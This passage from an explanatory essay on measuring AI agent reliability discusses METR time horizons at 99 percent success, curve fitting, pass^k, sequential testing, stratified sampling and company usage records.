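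The 50 and 80 percent horizons are weak evidence about the 99 percent horizon when all three come from the same fitted curve. Equal growth at 50 and 80 percent means that the slope b hasn't changed much, and METR's formula then makes the 99 percent horizon grow at the same rate, regardless of how agents actually perform on very short tasks. *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, the forum post with 95 and 99 percent trend lines discussed earlier, has the same weakness because it draws those lines using one average conversion factor for each success rate.

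A small difference between the two measured trends also becomes a large one at 99 percent. If the doubling time were 207 days at 50 percent and 220 days at 80 percent, the formula would give 257 days at 99 percent. A 13-day difference is too small to detect reliably in METR's data, since the margin of error on the 50 percent figure alone was about 40 days.

For individual models, the published horizons even imply that the 99 percent horizon has fallen. METR put the 50 and 80 percent horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 and 15 minutes, which gives a 99 percent horizon of 38 seconds. The formula gives 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 for Opus 4.6. Taken literally, these figures mean that the 99 percent horizon halved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 while the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold, which is hard to believe. METR changed both its tasks and its fitting method during this period, and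 the flatter slopes of recent models may come from noise and a few odd failures. But someone who rejects the falling figures for these reasons can't then use the same formula as evidence that the 99 percent horizon is rising.

The flat stretch is another reason for doubt. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of the models' ability, after rescaling, almost exactly matched METR's horizons, so ability seems to have risen steadily with time. If that continues, the flat stretch should make a horizon grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly before and after. The leading models' 50 percent horizons had passed through that range by early 2025, and their 99 percent horizons will pass through it later. The two horizons could therefore grow at different speeds in the same year, even if agents improve in the same way at tasks of every length.

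METR's expectation is still the most sensible default for growth over several years, because it would be strange if agents kept improving on long tasks without making fewer mistakes on short ones. But a buyer can't use it to predict when agents will reach a useful level of reliability. If all horizons double every 131 days, which is METR's more recent estimate, Ord's constant failure rate implies that the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length 2.2 years after the 50 percent horizon does. With METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the delay is 4 years.

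### Flexible curves and ceilings

In its January note, METR recommends a monotone spline with a logit link for anyone with enough good tasks to measure high success rates. A spline is a series of short curves joined smoothly end to end. "Monotone" means that predicted success never rises with task length, and the logit link keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100 percent. Because each piece depends mostly on tasks of about its own length, better results on four-hour tasks would no longer much affect the estimate for five-minute tasks.

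METR gave several reasons for not using a more complicated curve. The main one was that it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. The 80 percent horizon also began as little more than a check on the main result, and METR wanted a method that was easy to understand. A more complicated curve would also take longer to fit, and METR makes about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results. Barry fitted a separate spline to each model, and these splines did no better on unseen tasks than the simple curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian did better because they used all 26 models to estimate one shape.

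Sharing a curve shape across agents reduces the data needed for each one, but it makes the estimate of a new agent's reliability on short tasks depend partly on how older agents failed at them. Fitting a separate spline to each agent avoids this dependence. However, if the evaluator has only 20 tasks of about five minutes, the spline's estimate at that length should have a very wide uncertainty interval.

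A flexible curve also needs a way to handle failures that have nothing to do with task length, such as those on faulty tasks. Barry's 99.5 percent ceiling does this by replacing p(t) with

p(t) = c × g(t),

where c is the ceiling and g(t) is the ordinary curve, which still approaches 100 percent on short tasks. The curve no longer has to flatten to account for a few failures on trivial tasks. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50 percent horizon slightly and raised the 80 percent horizon from 70 to about 77 minutes. Barry based the figure of 99.5 percent loosely on research showing that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100.

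The 99 percent horizon can depend heavily on the choice of ceiling. We calculate that the agent with horizons of 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours 12 minutes at 80 percent has a 99 percent horizon of just under 5 minutes with no ceiling, 2.2 minutes with a ceiling of 99.5 percent, and 23 seconds with a ceiling of 99.1 percent. With a ceiling of 98.9 percent, the curve never reaches 99 percent, so there is no 99 percent horizon, just as there can't be one for a set in which 2 percent of the tasks are broken.

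An evaluator could estimate the ceiling from the data instead of choosing it, but would then need to measure agents' failure rate on the easiest tasks to within a fraction of a percentage point. That takes about as many short tasks as measuring the 99 percent horizon directly.

Even when the ceiling is measured precisely, the curve is the same whether the missing half percent comes from broken tasks or from the agent's careless mistakes. If broken tasks are the cause, the evaluator should ignore those failures and read the horizon from g(t), which gives 5 minutes for this agent. If the agent makes a careless mistake once in 200 tasks, the failures are real and the horizon is 2.2 minutes. Someone has to examine the failed runs to find out the cause.

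## Cheaper ways to learn about rare failures

An evaluator who can't run hundreds of independent tasks can still learn a good deal about an agent's rare failures by rerunning tasks, generating tiny tasks by computer, stopping a test early, searching where failures are likely, or studying the jobs people already give to agents. Each method relies on an assumption that a plain random sample of tasks doesn't need, which limits what the evaluator can conclude.

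### Running the same task again

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and changes orders or bookings in a database. A program then compares the database with the one correct outcome. The customer words things differently each time, so rerunning a task also tests whether the agent can handle small changes in the conversation.

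Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits people who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but not a customer who wants a refund and gets only one attempt.

Suppose two agents both succeed on 90 percent of runs. The erratic agent has a 90 percent chance on every task, while the consistent agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, is 43 percent for the erratic agent (0.9^8) and 90 percent for the consistent one. If both agents instead succeed on 99 percent of runs, the difference in pass^8 is small, with 92 percent for the erratic agent and 99 percent for the consistent one. It takes a hundred runs per task to make the difference obvious, when the erratic agent's score falls to 37 percent and the consistent agent's stays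 at 99 percent.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was below 25 percent. Its pass^8 would have been 2 percent if it had a 61 percent chance on every task, and 61 percent if every run of a task had the same result. Its success evidently varied both between tasks and between runs of the same task.

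To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. For nine successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 9/45, or 20 percent. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates pass^8 on average, and in this example it would give 43 percent.

Reruns are cheap. A retail run cost about 61 cents in 2024, including the simulated customer. Reruns also help find faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks with few or no successes.

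However, eight successes in eight runs show only that the agent's chance of success on that task is above about 69 percent, and rerunning a test can't reveal failures on tasks it doesn't include. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also points out that τ-bench's tasks take only minutes and that the original study didn't examine how consistency changes with task length.

### Measuring more than success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a wider set of measures around repeated runs. There are 12 of them, in four groups:

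- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when tools break, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They also tried five rewordings of each request and, in separate runs, made tools fail 20 percent of the time.

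Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while success rates rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

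These results don't carry over directly to agents that rarely fail. The consistency measure is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. For an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time, it is 0.04 if every task has a 60 percent chance of success, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. At 99 percent success, the two values are much closer, at 0.96 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent is automatically consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. This reply is fair for now but gets weaker as success rates rise.

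Predictability stays useful at high success rates. Suppose an agent fails 3 jobs in 100 and marks 5 as doubtful, including 2 of the 3 failures. If a person takes over those 5, the agent's success rate rises from 97 percent on all 100 jobs to 98.9 percent on the other 95. In the study, newer models' average confidence had come closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, though, their confidence had become no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, which is what this kind of handover requires.

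The study covers two tests, each with one set of agent software, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where possible, the researchers ran the models at minimum randomness, which may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Thousands of tiny tasks

One proposal for METR is to test for 99.9 percent success with many very short tasks that a program can check. If a program also generates the tasks, the test needs no human graders and almost all the grades should be right. An evaluator could easily run the 2,995 tasks needed to show that success rate.

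The tasks have to be different, and METR has far fewer than a thousand distinct one-minute tasks. Running 40 of them 25 times each would produce 1,000 results, but with a correlation of 0.7 between runs of the same task, those would carry only as much information as 56 independent results. A task generator avoids this problem, but the result applies only to the kind of task it produces, such as adding numbers or sorting lists.

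Joining small steps into a chain makes rare failures easier to see. Suppose one agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right and another gets 99.99 percent. On 100 single steps, both will probably have a perfect score. On chains of 1,000 steps, the first finishes without an error 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, so 30 chains would usually be enough to tell them apart. The evaluator needs only a few dozen tasks, although the agents still have to carry out thousands of steps.

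Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for such chains. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is Ord's constant failure rate with steps in place of minutes.

| Steps done correctly | Chain length at 50% success | Chain length at 99% success |
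|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate tenfold lets it complete a chain of steps ten times longer, even though its score on single steps hardly changes. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

They then checked whether the chance of an error stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet even for the best model they ran this way, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free total fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that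 drop would have taken 69 turns.

Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers edited the conversation so that earlier answers contained more errors, the models made more errors at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not. In a single turn, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps with 50 percent success, and Claude Sonnet 4 could complete 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 3,000 steps and could complete only about 30 steps with 99 percent success.

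Accuracy on short steps can therefore overestimate success on longer work if errors lead to more errors, or underestimate it if the agent notices and repairs them. Sinha and colleagues also deliberately supplied the plan and the knowledge, while someone doing a month of real work spends much of it finding out what the steps should be.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that splitting up a task can let language models complete over a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs but almost never with many more.

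Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for every move and includes only the information needed for that move. It collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It also discards answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

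pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

We calculate that a model with 99 percent accuracy per move would finish the whole puzzle 34 percent of the time with k = 3 and 99 percent of the time with k = 4, using about four answers per move. A fairly small model completed the actual run without errors.

The method works only if people can divide the job into small steps in advance and the model gives the right answer to each step more often than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer, voting confirms the mistake, as a second attempt did for the accounting firm's unusual client.

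The run is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If the moves are independent, a million correct moves rule out an error rate above about three per million. But the run is only one success at the whole task, and that rules out only success rates below 5 percent.

### Stopping a test early

MAKER's voting rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Evaluators can use the same test to reduce the number of runs they need. After every task, they divide the probability that a good agent would produce the results so far by the probability that a bad one would. They stop when the ratio is high enough to judge the agent good or low enough to judge it bad.

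Suppose the good agent succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the bad one 99 percent. Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.009 and each failure divides it by 10. The evaluator passes the agent when the ratio reaches 20 and fails it when the ratio drops to 1/20. An agent with no failures passes after 332 tasks, and an agent that fails twice in the first 179 tasks fails the test.

We calculate that this takes about 420 tasks on average for the good agent and 250 for the bad one. A fixed test that allows two failures needs 628 tasks for nearly the same chances of a right decision. The evaluator can stop the fixed test at the third failure, so part of the saving on bad agents is possible with that test too. The full saving on good agents remains, at about 200 tasks. If an expert needs 20 hours at $100 an hour to grade each result, this saves about $400,000.

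An evaluator still has to prepare more tasks than the test uses on average, because nobody knows beforehand when it will end. The test tends to run longest for agents with success rates between the two chosen values. The tasks must come in random order, and the grades have to arrive one after another, which is awkward if each task runs for a week. The test is also designed to produce a decision, and the share of successes when it stops is a biased estimate of the agent's success rate.

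### Looking for failures where they are likely

An evaluator who has a good idea of what an agent gets wrong can waste fewer tests by running more of them on the risky jobs, and then weight the results by how common each kind of job is.

Suppose 5 percent of an office's invoices involve two currencies. The evaluator tests 200 of these and 200 ordinary invoices. The agent fails on 30 of the two-currency invoices, or 15 percent, and on none of the ordinary ones. Its estimated failure rate in normal use is 5 percent of 15 percent, or 0.75 percent. If the agent really never fails on ordinary invoices, a random sample would need about 4,700 invoices to give an equally precise estimate.

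That "if" matters a lot for a 99 percent claim. By the rule for perfect scores, an agent that handles 200 ordinary invoices without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent on such invoices. Ordinary invoices make up 95 percent of the work, so failures on them alone could put the agent below the standard. Extra tests on risky jobs measure a known weakness well, but they can't rule out unknown ones among the ordinary jobs.

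The weights also have to be right. If 10 percent of the office's invoices involve two currencies, the estimated failure rate doubles to 1.5 percent. An evaluator who doesn't know how common each kind of job is can still search for failures and give the developer a useful list of faults, but can't calculate a success rate from it.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rare behaviours of language models from a small sample of requests. They estimated each request's probability of producing a bad response, which is often tiny but measurable. They used the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. Testers can use the forecast to anticipate a failure that has not yet appeared in an ordinary test. The method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the sample, and on the sample being representative of the requests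 people will really make.

### Records of real use

A company whose staff use agents all day can measure reliability on those jobs instead of inventing test tasks. With 100,000 independent jobs on record and a success rate of 99 percent, the sampling error is well below a tenth of a percentage point. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the company knows which jobs succeeded.

OpenAI's figures from its own researchers are the most detailed public example. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates from August to October of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

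Nobody timed a person on these tasks, so their lengths are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent sort past sessions into successes and failures. The agent used only tasks whose real outcome it could find and left out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed a person to step in at least once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the November figures use an updated method and count only tasks completed without human intervention.

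Leaving out uncertain cases does little harm when half the tasks fail, but it could make a 99 percent estimate badly wrong. Suppose a company's records show 891 clear successes, 9 clear failures and 100 uncertain cases. The success rate is 99 percent if the uncertain cases are left out, but could be anything from 89.1 to 99.1 percent if they are included. Some apparently finished jobs shouldn't count as successes either. TechRadar reports that some of the agents' apparently completed work contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

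People also choose which jobs to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't measure improvement alone. Changes in delegation can even hide progress. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99 percent of easy jobs and 80 percent of hard ones. If 10 percent of its jobs are hard, its overall success rate is 97.1 percent. A better version succeeds on 99.5 percent of easy jobs and 85 percent of hard ones, so people trust it with more hard jobs, which now make up 40 percent of its work. Its overall success rate falls to 93.7 percent.

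This selection is a problem when a company compares two months or two agents, or uses the rate to justify delegating work that people have so far kept for themselves. A company that only wants to know how its current arrangement is doing can ignore it, because the delegated jobs are the ones it cares about.

### Do the records contradict METR's horizons?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that the 80 percent horizons at Google and OpenAI are far shorter than one would predict from a general index of AI ability and METR's past results. The horizons are nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while the predictions are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

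The prediction that Naam criticises is extrapolated from a historical pattern in which METR's 80 percent horizon doubled with every five extra points on the index. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of four hours, which is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. Naam accepts a tenfold difference between an expert and METR's contractors. Allowing for that difference leaves a gap of about 1.5 to 3 times against the measured horizon and about 3 to 4 times against the predictions. These comparisons are rough because they involve different companies' models, but the unexplained part is much smaller than the unadjusted gaps.

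The choice of 80 percent success also matters. We fitted METR's formula to OpenAI's two published length bands, placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, and both 80 percent horizons are much shorter than the tasks. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every 150 days, which is fairly close to METR's 131 days. The 80 percent horizon grew by only 30 percent over the same period. These figures support Naam's claim of slow growth at 80 percent success but not at 50 percent.

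OpenAI's way of counting failures could explain part of that. A task may count as a failure because a researcher changed plans and interrupted the agent, or asked for something nobody could do. Such failures happen at every task length, so they flatten the curve and shorten the 80 percent horizon most. We calculate that if 10 percent of OpenAI's October tasks had failed for reasons like these, the 80 percent horizon without them would be 26 minutes instead of 16. At 20 percent, it would be 44 minutes. Naam adjusted for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for broken tools, and says his conclusions hardly change, but nobody outside the company can check how many such cases there were.

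Naam is right that choosing tasks a program can grade favors tidier work. His evidence is a strong argument against using a METR horizon to forecast what an agent will do unsupervised in an office. It is weaker evidence that METR has measured its own tasks badly, because the two sets of figures involve different work, different people and different definitions of success. An evaluator could settle much of the dispute by timing METR's contractors on a random sample of the companies' real tasks and grading the agents' work on those tasks by hand.

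### Choosing a method

Comparing two agents is the easiest job. The evaluator should give both agents the same tasks and look at those where only one succeeded. Suppose one agent fails 9 of 300 tasks, and the other fails 3 of those 9 and no others. If the agents were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same agent only about 3 percent of the time. An evaluator who treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of tasks would put the chance of so large a difference at about 14 percent, and might attribute it to luck. Broken tasks that both agents fail don't affect the comparison, so the set doesn't have to be nearly as free of them as one used to support a claim of 99 percent reliability. Generated chains of steps are also useful here if the evaluator cares about that kind of step.

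An evaluator will find more faults per dollar by rewording requests, making tools fail and concentrating on awkward cases than by testing at random, because finding failures doesn't require a representative sample. Rerunning a failed case then shows whether the fault appears every time. Complaints and corrections in usage records can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

Certifying a success rate still requires a random sample of independent tasks with carefully checked grades. A company can make that sample cheaper by drawing it from its own records. If it picks 300 past jobs at random, has the agent redo them in a safe copy of its systems, and pays two people to grade each result, the grading costs about $60,000 at an hour per review. The company doesn't have to write the tasks. It also doesn't have to measure how long they take people, which it would need to estimate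 a time horizon but not a success rate.
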